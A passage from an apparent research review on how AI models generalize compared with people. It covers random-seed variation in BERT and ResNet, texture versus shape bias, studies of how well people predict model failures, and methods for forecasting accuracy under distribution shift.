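| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The versions of ResNet-50 were nearly identical in accuracy on ordinary photographs but varied about 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A version's accuracy on ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting how it would compare with the others on pixelated ones. Still, pixelation lowered accuracy by 56 points on average, and the drop for a typical version was within a few points of that, so someone who had tested one version on pixelated images could have predicted the accuracy of the rest fairly well. In this experiment, the seed affected the details of failure much more than the size of the drop in accuracy.

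D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Accuracy varied more among the versions on these images than on the standard test. The researchers also measured calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches the actual frequency of disease. Two versions had almost the same calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic choosing between them on the standard results would have had no reason to prefer either.

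Random choices made a much larger difference in a language task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, which means they trained each copy further on a narrower task, in this case deciding whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial values of a small final layer.

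Every version scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. On average, two versions gave the same answer 93.1% of the time. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 items and wrong on another 526. They would have looked almost interchangeable on error consistency, the measure of shared mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs designed so that a shortcut would fail. The shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while random guessing would have scored 50%. On pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

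So systems that agree on tested items, even on which ones they get wrong, may still disagree on a new kind of item. This supports the premise that strategies that have matched so far can diverge in the next condition. Some results varied little, though. No version scored more than 4% on passive sentences, where "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers", so one version's results there would have predicted those of the other 99 very well.

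*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the more successful versions used grammar, while the others treated a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words. Earlier research cited in the paper found that the two groups occupy separate regions of the space of possible internal numbers, with low training error in each. BERT could apparently reach at least two good solutions, and the random choices determined which one it reached.

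McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to BERT's weak inductive bias, which leaves many solutions equally attractive. They contrast BERT with children, who hear very different sentences and still end up with similar grammars. The experiment had no human participants, so this comparison rests on the linguist Noam Chomsky's work. They suggest that giving models stronger biases or training them on a wider range of sentences could make the versions agree. A bias would have to favor the right grammatical rules, but it would not need to come from human psychology.

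D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in reliance on stereotypes. They trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each resulting model 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 versions matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then had each version rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other jobs. The difference between the two ratings correlated with the actual share of women in each job at about 0.3 for some versions and 0.7 for others. The researchers could not have told from the standard test which versions depended more on gender.

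### Evidence from larger language models

BERT is tiny by current standards, and these experiments are from 2019 and 2020. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare large models across several seeds, because fine-tuning them is expensive. Its own test used three seeds per model, while McCoy and colleagues compared a hundred versions of BERT.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) argues that overall scores can hide the effects of random seeds in large language models too. In its opening example, a model is fine-tuned with two different seeds, and both versions score 60% but only 20% of their predictions overlap. Two systems that are each right on 60% of the items must both be right on at least 20% of them, so this is the smallest overlap possible, and the example is better read as an illustration than as a typical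 result. It also involves an ordinary test, so it does not show how much large models differ in new conditions.

Users of the same chatbot release normally get the same trained model, so the random seed used in training cannot explain why the chatbot treats two of them differently. But each new release comes from a new training run. If large models vary as BERT did, a company could retrain a model, see the same test scores, and release a system that behaves differently in situations the company had not tested.

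### Texture and shape in real networks

The cat with elephant skin is one of the mixed shape-and-texture images that Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. The 2020 comparison of errors later reused these images. The researchers used only source pictures that all four of their networks recognized correctly, so that a network's answer would reflect which of two usable cues it favored. They told human participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

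The usual measure, which *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) writes out as a formula, is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is the share of answers that match an image's shape, out of all answers that match either its shape or its texture. If a network labels 200 of 1,000 images by shape, 600 by texture and 200 as something else, its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%. Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

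Training on ImageNet puts little pressure on a network to rely on shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could examine only 9-by-9-pixel patches and could not relate one patch to another. It included the right category in its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, compared with 92.9% for the standard network. Patches that small can't contain the outline of an elephant, so a network can do most of the task without outlines.

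They then repainted every training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a cue. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more accurate than the standard network on almost every type of distortion they tried, apart from blur, although it had not trained on any of them. The same architecture can therefore learn either rule, depending on its training data.

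### Is it really texture?

Later researchers have questioned whether these images test what they are meant to test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the "texture" also contained color and pieces of outline, and filled the background as well as the object. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which could have biased them toward shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* also shows examples in which outlines had leaked into the texture.

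Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of making cues compete. They smoothed images to reduce texture, and cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape. A 3-by-3 grid broke up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also broke up smaller parts. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered images, this time with written category names. The table shows how much of their accuracy on the original images they kept.

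| Classifier | Overall outline disrupted | Smaller parts disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | – | 62% | – |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer network | – | 65% | – |
| People | – | 76% | – |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depended on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, rather than mainly on texture. The 80% result after smoothing is weak support for this because, by the study's own measurements, this kind of smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle removed more than four-fifths of the shape. The 28% result after shuffling is stronger support, because shuffling left the texture intact and a network that relied only on texture should have still performed well.

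The dispute is about which cue the networks used, but in both experiments people and older networks responded very differently to the same change in an image. The newer training methods brought networks much closer to people, and models trained on both images and text were the closest. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) likewise found that adding language to training made networks rely more on shape. Its standard networks still relied mostly on texture, but it measured this with the kind of conflicting images that Burgert and colleagues criticize.

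It is also unclear whether a preference for shape makes a network robust. Burgert and colleagues cite research in which repainting the training images improved robustness whether or not it increased shape bias, and other research in which neither kind of bias reliably predicted generalization. Making a network more humanlike in this respect may therefore not help it handle new conditions.

### How people and networks learn new categories

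A network might share people's preference for shape and still have a different inductive bias. To separate the two, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, had people and networks learn to sort images of artificial objects made of colored patches into five categories that were new to both. In the first four experiments, each category had a characteristic shape and one other identifying feature, which was the position of a single colored patch, the color of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the color of the whole object.

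Test images then separated the features. Some had both, some had only one, and some combined the shape of one category with the other feature of a different category. A learner that used shape would do well whenever the shape was present and score 20%, the rate for guessing, when it was missing. People showed this pattern when the other feature was patch position, segment color or patch size, with 25 people in each experiment. They scored between 20% and 24% on images without the shape, so they had learned nothing useful about the other feature. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet learned something about shape in most cases but relied more on the other feature.

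Malhotra and colleagues next made shape less reliable, so that it identified the category in only 80% of the training images, while the other feature did so in all of them. The network switched almost entirely to the more reliable feature. People ignored that feature and kept using shape.

Malhotra and colleagues repeated the test with a ResNet-50 trained to prefer shape using the repainted images. It too favored the other feature once that feature was more reliable, even when they froze 49 of its 50 layers and let only the last one learn. The repainted images had changed which rule the network used, but had not made it choose rules the way people do. A network would at least keep its rule if it were not trained further. But if a developer gave a network humanlike preferences and then trained it on something new, it could lose those preferences, and the developer could not have predicted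 this from the earlier tests.

People's bias appears to come partly from the limits of memory and attention. In another experiment the objects had no consistent shape, so only the other feature could identify the category. People scored 98.7% when that feature was the color of the whole object and 52.4% when it was patch size. With segment color and patch position they did no better than guessing, while the network learned all four features. New participants who were told which feature to look for, given more time and offered a larger bonus still did not score above chance on those two features. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that keeping track of five segments and matching each color to a category is too much for working memory, which does not constrain a network.

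They also acknowledge that they could not control for every difference between the people and the networks. Their adult participants had spent a lifetime in a world where shape is usually informative, and the networks had not.

Humanlike generalization was a disadvantage for accuracy here, and people did not always generalize the same way. When the color of the whole object and its shape were equally reliable, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on color. The two groups would tend to give different answers, much like two versions of BERT, if an object had the shape of one category and the color of another. If people split this way when two obvious cues are available, knowing that a system generalizes like a person is not enough to predict what it will do.

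### Predictive features that people don't use

People and animals also learn shortcuts. A student may memorize a chapter without understanding it, and rats in a maze experiment found their way by the smell of the paint. Animals that have learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fail to learn a second signal that predicts it equally well. People also recognize objects faster in their usual surroundings, although Geirhos and colleagues note that missing context affects people much less than networks. Machines seem to differ from people and animals in which shortcuts they take and how heavily they depend on them.

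Some researchers question whether cues that people ignore are shortcuts. The debate centers on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes them to "non-robust features" in ordinary data. These are patterns that predict the right label very well, but people cannot interpret them and tiny changes can disrupt them.

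In one experiment, researchers altered photographs imperceptibly so that a network gave them randomly chosen labels, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They then trained a new network on the altered photographs with those labels. The labels look wrong to a person, because only the imperceptible patterns connect them to the images. Yet the new network did well on ordinary, unaltered photographs, so the patterns must also occur in real cats and dogs. The philosopher Cameron Buckner reviews this finding in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), along with a companion result. Removing such patterns, called non-robust features, from the training images made networks harder to fool but less accurate on natural images.

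Buckner asks whether people would use these features if they could see them, and in some cases they might have good reason to. A doctor who could see a faint pattern that reliably accompanied a disease would want to use it, even if it weren't in any textbook. On this view, a network that relies on the pattern is using a real feature of the world that people miss, and forcing it to generalize like a person would lose that information.

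But the metal token in the X-rays also carried real information, as long as the scans came from the same hospitals. A feature that predicts the label in the available data may or may not predict it in new data, and people's inability to see the feature isn't evidence either way. The doctor would want to know whether the faint pattern came from the disease or from the scanner. If it came from the disease, a network using it could be dependable on a new scanner even if it didn't read scans the way any doctor does.

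Not every adversarial example involves such a feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some are "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of trained weights (the internal numbers of a network). Networks trained on similar data can pick up the same non-robust feature, which helps explain why an image that fools one network often fools another, and why studying one can help predict how another will behave. A bug, however, may disappear when the developer retrains the network with a new random seed, and a different bug may take its place.

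## Can people foresee where a model will fail?

Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot with a tax question has usually seen it answer a few other questions and has to guess from those answers. According to the argument for humanlike generalization, she guesses by assuming that the chatbot generalizes as she does. If so, she should tend to predict that a model will do what she would do, and her predictions should be less accurate for models than for other people.

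### Forecasts that follow one's own choices

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested this with economic decisions. In January 2025, 300 American adults made nine choices with tokens worth real money, such as how much to bet or how many of 100 tokens to give a stranger. They then predicted the average choice of a chatbot (GPT-4o) acting for a human user in the same problems, and earned a bonus if they came within 10%.

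Participants gave away 27 of the 100 tokens on average and predicted that the chatbot would give 32, but it gave 49. In a game where each of two players always earns more by not cooperating, 57% of participants cooperated. They predicted that the chatbot would cooperate 51% of the time, but it cooperated 10% of the time. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people did than to what the chatbot did.

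Individual forecasts also followed individual choices. He and colleagues describe a person's forecast as

forecast = ρ·(own choice) + (1 − ρ)·(average human choice) + r·b

where b is the difference between the chatbot's choice and the average human one. The number ρ measures how far people project their own preferences onto the chatbot, and r measures how much of its difference from people they anticipate. A forecaster who understood the chatbot perfectly would have a ρ of 0 and an r of 1. The estimates of ρ ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, and those of r from 0.08 to 0.20. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average, for example, expected the chatbot to give about 3.5 more. Participants who used AI tools often were no more accurate than the rest.

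In September 2025, 300 new participants predicted the choices of other people. They projected their own preferences about as strongly, but their average forecasts were much better. They expected others to give 24 of the 100 tokens, and the true figure was 20. Projection therefore worked better for predicting people than for predicting the chatbot, as the argument implies.

Comparing averages makes people look easier to predict than they are. Generous participants overestimate other people's generosity and stingy ones underestimate it, and these errors cancel out in the average. A forecast for any one person could still be far off.

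### What one answer implies about another question

Choices about money have no correct answer, so they can't show whether people foresee a model's mistakes. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied mistakes directly in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They use the term "human generalization function" for how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will get another right.

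Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections and covered subjects including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

When the questions were paired at random, most people did not change their estimates. To find pairs that did change them, the researchers ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, the small language model from the random-seed experiments, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates. They then used more of those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 examples in all.

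People's revisions were fairly predictable. On 492 new pairs, BERT had an AUC of 0.81, which means it would rank a pair that changed people's beliefs above one that did not 81% of the time. A method based only on whether the model's first answer was right had an AUC of 0.60. People took a mistake in chemistry as evidence about metabolism, but they saw no connection between a television sitcom and arithmetic. Wrong answers also affected them more than right ones. The average chance of a revision, as predicted by BERT, was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

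People's expectations can follow a regular pattern and still be wrong. Participants who saw a model solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Meta's Llama-2 70B solved the economics problem and got the arithmetic wrong. It also solved a puzzle about players swapping positions in a soccer match, then failed an almost identical one.

### How a more capable model can do worse

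Vafa and colleagues illustrate the harm this can do with two models. One can do only arithmetic. The other, a stronger model, can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first.

Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. She sees the weaker model fail at calculus, gives it only the arithmetic, and gets 100 right answers. She sees the stronger model succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus, assumes that it can do everything in between, and gives it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $9, the weaker model earns her $100 and the stronger one loses her $700. The stronger model would have earned her $200 if she had known to leave out the questions it would get wrong.

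Vafa and colleagues tested eight real models for this problem on 500 sampled pairs of questions, using BERT to estimate what people would believe. If people gave the model a probability b of being right, the score for that question was b when it was right and α(1 − b) when it was wrong. The researchers rescaled the total so that a perfect score was 1. A larger α gives mistakes more weight, and each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when she is at least α/(1 + α) sure of the answer. The table shows four of the models.

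| Model | User needs 50% confidence | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. A capable model gives many right answers, and each one makes people more confident that it will answer related questions correctly, including those it will get wrong. A capable person's right answers have the same effect, but she tends to make mistakes on questions that other people also find hard.

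The differences in the last column are small. At that setting, nearly the whole score comes from questions the model got wrong, so 0.379 means that people's estimated confidence in GPT-4 averaged about 62% on those questions. For Alpaca, a much weaker model, it was about 61%. GPT-4's advantage clearly disappears when mistakes count heavily, but a difference of one percentage point on 500 pairs is weak evidence that it was the worst. The beliefs were also estimates, and nobody in the study gave a model real work.

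### Easy for people, hard for the model

A user who treats a model like a person will expect it to succeed at whatever people find easy. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested that expectation on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text edits. Each item's difficulty score was the percentage of people expected to fail it. For example, unscrambling "efe" scored 18 and unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" scored 97.

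All the models became less accurate as items became harder for people, so human difficulty was a useful guide to their average performance. But even the strongest models failed some very easy items, so low difficulty did not guarantee a correct answer. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium or high difficulty. Even on the easiest items, no model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy. GPT-4 came closest to being reliable on easy items, with almost perfect scores on easy science questions.

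Progress can make failures harder to foresee, as it did with addition. Early models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody relied on them for arithmetic. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, and people began using them as calculators. But a model would fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" and succeed when given "3913 + 92 =".

Later models were also less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. People checking the answers to difficult questions often missed these errors. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that people are poor at using a question's difficulty to decide which answers to reject.

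These particular failures are in the past, but in a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar examples from 2024 models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the examples were hand-picked, they show that such failures still happened but not how often. More recent models may fail in a more orderly way, at least in some fields. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and the errors were concentrated in probability calculations and areas where the science is still changing. A geneticist could learn to double-check those two kinds of question.

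Sometimes the difficulty of a problem for people doesn't predict whether a model will fail on it. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, but it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found a stronger relationship, probably because their tasks went well beyond school level, up to sums with 100-digit numbers.

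### Judging a model by its easy mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on these problems and 222 to predict a randomly chosen person's. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 points higher, participants' estimates of success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants seem to have suspected that ChatGPT was different from people, but they still relied on how hard the problems were for people, which was useless for predicting ChatGPT's success.

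Participants also lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, which is sensible when judging a person. Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong students get 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, while weak students get 80% and 20%. If the student fails an easy problem, the probability that she is strong drops from 50% to about 5%. If she fails a hard one, it drops only to 33%. But ChatGPT failed easy and hard problems equally often, so failing an easy problem was no stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one.

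The same thing happened outside the laboratory with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some of its real mistakes, which were either understandable or strange. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, an answer about where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while an answer about baby food is a strange one. Other parents had rated the two kinds of mistake as equally useless. Among participants who saw the understandable mistakes, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot instead of a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. Dewey was usually very accurate, so many of those who turned it down were probably rejecting a good tool.

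This result conflicts with that of Anthis and colleagues, who found that failures on easy diagrams discouraged people barely more than failures on hard ones. Their participants watched ten attempts and could count the successes, while parents who saw only mistakes had little to judge by except how strange the mistakes were.

### Learning an unfamiliar pattern

Defenders of unhumanlike systems can reply that users might learn where a model fails, as drivers learn how an unfamiliar car handles.

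Dreyfuss and Raux tested this too. They sorted problems into a blue set, on which people succeeded 78% of the time, and a green set, on which people succeeded 23% of the time. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or the AI, and found out after each whether their choice had succeeded. They then made a final decision for each color. The best plan was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI.

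Half of the 117 participants saw an AI that had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. Of these, 55% ended with the best plan, while 34% gave everything to the AI. The other half saw the same AI presented as a "black box" without human features, and 73% of them ended with the best plan, while 15% gave everything to the AI. Most people could therefore learn a pattern quite unlike their own, and more of them did so when the AI was not presented as humanlike.

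However, the experiment made learning easy, because the colors marked exactly where the AI's performance relative to people's would change. Problems outside a laboratory have no such markers. Users who have to discover the boundary themselves will find a simple one, such as "fails on photographs taken at night", much sooner than one that depends on several conditions at once. Even with the colors, more than a quarter of the black-box group missed the best plan. Missing it made little difference, since giving every problem to the AI would produce about 13 successes in 20 problems and the best plan about 14.

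Other evidence is less encouraging. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others, and keep expecting this after seeing evidence against it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that people can never fully correct their misperceptions of what an AI can do. It also cites an experiment in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident. People learn little from experience if they don't find out when they were wrong.

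Rare failures are hard to learn from even when users notice every one. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, a user needs about 3,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. To see 20 failures, which might be enough to notice what they have in common, she would need about 20,000 uses. By then the developer may have released a new version with a different pattern of failures. Past use also can't reveal failures that occur only in conditions that have not arisen yet.

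Users can also lose feedback by giving up on an AI early. Participants in the color experiment saw only the result of their own choice, so anyone who stopped using the AI after a few bad results would have learned nothing more about it.

### Would humanlike mistakes be easier to predict?

People predict other people better than they predict models, but this may be because they know more about each other, so it doesn't prove that making a model more humanlike would make it easier to predict. Vafa and colleagues partly ruled out this explanation in a small additional experiment on chemistry questions and logic puzzles. They told participants that the answers came from either people or AI systems, without saying which, so any difference in the forecasts had to come from the answers themselves. When participants were confident that the next answer would be right, or confident that it would be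 wrong, they were correct more often if a person was answering. For language models, confidence and accuracy were less clearly related.

This is close to a direct test, and it favors the view that humanlike generalization helps people make predictions. But it used only two kinds of question and 15 people's answers. People and models also differ in ways besides how they generalize, including how often they are right.

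He and colleagues show mathematically that people who overestimate a model's likeness to themselves can be worse off when it becomes somewhat more like them. Suppose a user notices only half of a model's deviation from the choice she would want, and the harm equals the square of the deviation. Her alternative is a rule of thumb with an average harm of 1. If the model's deviation is 2.1, she perceives 1.05, expects a harm of about 1.1, and keeps to her rule. If an update reduces the deviation to 1.9, she perceives 0.95, expects a harm of about 0.9, and lets the model decide, which causes an actual harm of about 3.6 instead of the rule's average of 1.

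A decisive experiment would vary only how humanlike a model's mistakes are. Researchers could train several versions of one image classifier to be equally accurate under every distortion but to differ in error consistency with people, which measures shared mistakes. Accuracy must be equal because a model that is right 95% of the time is easier to forecast than one that is right 60% of the time, whatever its mistakes are like. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (2023) similarly argues that a fair comparison of what people and AI find difficult has to give both the same starting conditions.

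Participants would see a model version's answers on some distortions and then predict its answers on distortions they had not seen. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017) proposed two tasks that would be suitable: predicting whether an AI that answers questions about pictures will be right, and predicting its exact answer. The second task would show whether people can foresee that the model will call a blurred cat a dog rather than a bottle.

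One version should make mistakes that are simple but not humanlike, such as failing whenever the object is on the left of the picture. Some participants should also get hundreds of rounds of feedback before making their forecasts. If people still predicted the humanlike version best on new distortions after that practice, the result would strongly support the argument for humanlike generalization. If practice made them equally good at predicting the other versions, being humanlike would mainly help beginners. If people predicted the left-side version as well as the humanlike one, a model's mistakes would only need to be simple for people to foresee them, whether or not they were humanlike.

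## Can failures be predicted or caught when a model does not err like a person?

People predict a model's behavior partly by asking what they would do themselves, which works badly when the model is unlike them. An engineer who knows how hundreds of earlier models performed in fog can instead estimate how the next one will perform, without knowing which cues it uses. The argument for humanlike generalization assumes that, in new conditions, no such method can replace asking what a person would do. When predictions fail, a person or a second model may still catch the mistake before it does harm, and a checker is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the system it checks.

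### From familiar data to shifted data

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on new examples of the kind it had trained on and on data with a distribution shift. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points for many shifts lay almost exactly on a line. R², the share of the variation in one accuracy that the other accounts for, was 0.99 for fog added to small photographs, 0.98 for satellite images from later years, and 0.996 for a new set of ImageNet test photographs that researchers had collected by following the original procedure.

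The line is straight only on a stretched scale. The probit function Φ⁻¹, which comes from the bell curve, spreads out accuracies that crowd together near 0% or 100%. On that scale

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

where a and b depend on the shift. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimated a at 0.834 and b at −0.228 for the foggy photographs. A model that is right on 95% of clear photographs should then be right on about 87% of foggy ones, and a model at 85% should drop to about 74%.

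The same line held for convolutional networks, vision transformers and much older methods, such as labeling an image by finding the most similar training images. Placing a model on the line did not require knowing whether it relied on shape or texture. This is good evidence that average performance can be predictable in systems that don't see as people do.

The forecast gives only an average, so it can't identify which foggy photographs a model will get wrong. It also requires estimates of a and b from models already tested in fog. If nobody has tested any model in a condition, the line suggests only that whichever of two models does better on familiar data will probably do better there too.

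Miller and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to explain why the line appears. Each of two categories is a round cloud of points in a space with d dimensions, and a classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary. A shift changes the clouds' spread and the distance between them, and pushes them in a random direction. When d is large, a random direction almost certainly runs nearly parallel to the boundary, so the push moves few points across it. The other two changes affect all the classifiers alike, which keeps them on a line. Departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

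This works only if the push is unrelated to the classifiers, since someone who knew them could choose a direction that hurts some far more than others. Removing a shortcut also affects models unequally. Taking away the grass, for example, hurts only the models that identify cows by grass.

Under some real shifts, models do not all fall on one line. In one task, models looked for breast cancer in tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new slides. On small photographs with random noise, R² was 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, networks that had first learned from ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained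 from scratch, so a forecaster would also have to know how a model was trained.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Suppose a hospital has a thousand scans from a new scanner but no confirmed diagnoses yet. It can't measure a network's accuracy on them, but it can count how often two networks give the same answer. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of networks also follows a line from familiar to shifted data, and that for neural networks this line nearly coincides with the line for accuracy. They estimate accuracy in three steps:

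1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on familiar data and on the new data.
2. Fit a line to these agreement rates, which gives estimates of a and b.
3. Apply a and b to each network's accuracy on familiar data.

For the foggy photographs, the agreement line has a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. It predicts that a network with 95% accuracy on clear photographs will score 88.3% in fog, one percentage point more than the accuracy line predicts.

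A refined version of the method missed the true accuracy by an average of 1.5 points in fog and 1.3 points on the satellite images, but by 5.5 points on the cancer slides and 5.0 on the wildlife photographs. The agreement rates on those last two sets were also widely scattered, with R² values of 0.23 and 0.42, so an engineer could have seen without any labels that the estimates were unreliable. The rival methods in the comparison did not provide a similar way to spot unreliable estimates.

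Unlike the accuracy line, the method doesn't require anyone to have scored a model in the new condition. It still needs images from that condition, so it can't forecast how a model will handle a kind of glare that no camera has yet recorded. It also depends on agreement and accuracy following the same line, a regularity that nobody has fully explained. Baek and colleagues see no prior reason to expect it, and it doesn't hold for older kinds of classifier.

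The method also does not work automatically for large pretrained models, because copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained network may be too alike. Two models that both rely on grass to recognize cows can agree about a cow on the beach and both be wrong. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), only copies that started with different random values in their final layer reliably showed the pattern. Combining models with different pretraining could also produce it.

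### What an average hides

A model can have higher overall accuracy than another but be less accurate in the conditions that make up most of the test. Suppose two wildlife classifiers are tested on 300 daylight photographs and 700 infrared ones from a new location. The first gets 95% of the daylight photographs and 60% of the infrared ones right. The second gets 60% and 65% right. The first looks like the safer choice because it scores 70.5% overall and the second scores 63.5%, but the first is less accurate on the infrared photographs, which are 70% of the total.

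In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real data. They wrote a program that searches shifted data for a subset on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. In one test, 1,800 models learned to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections and were then tested on a fifth. The correlation between accuracy on familiar X-rays and accuracy on new ones was 0.86 across the whole fifth collection, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the total. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the lining around the lungs, so a hospital that picked the model with the best score could have picked a poor one for those patients.

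In photographs from one wildlife camera, the correlation was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images. The subset included infrared shots and partly hidden bobcats, while the other photographs included daylight shots of bobcats in the middle of the frame.

A program that searches thousands of examples for a subset that reverses the correlation might find one by luck. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets using some models and checked them on others. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified images had almost none, so hard images alone did not explain the reversal. The reversing subsets ranged from three quarters of the X-rays to 6% of a set of sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the positive trend is "often" an artifact of averaging, but softened this to "can be"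 in the published abstract.

The shifts in these benchmarks may be too mild. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) identify when a shift exposes a model's reliance on a misleading cue, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading test sets they audited still showed the line, which suggests that these sets leave the misleading cues intact. An R² of 0.99 may therefore be a poor guide to the shifts that matter most for safety, even if it is reliable for mild ones.

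Errors in the training labels can reverse the trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports an experiment with handwritten digits whose color usually indicated the right answer. When some training labels were wrong and the models trained long enough to memorize them, the models that did better on familiar data did worse once color became less informative. With correct labels, or with training that stopped early, the usual positive correlation between the two accuracies returned.

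### Forecasting single answers

Someone asking a chatbot a question needs to know the chance that this particular answer will be right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, estimate this chance by comparing what a question demands with what a model can do. They wrote 18 rating scales, covering abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, several areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual or how long a task is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". They used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales.

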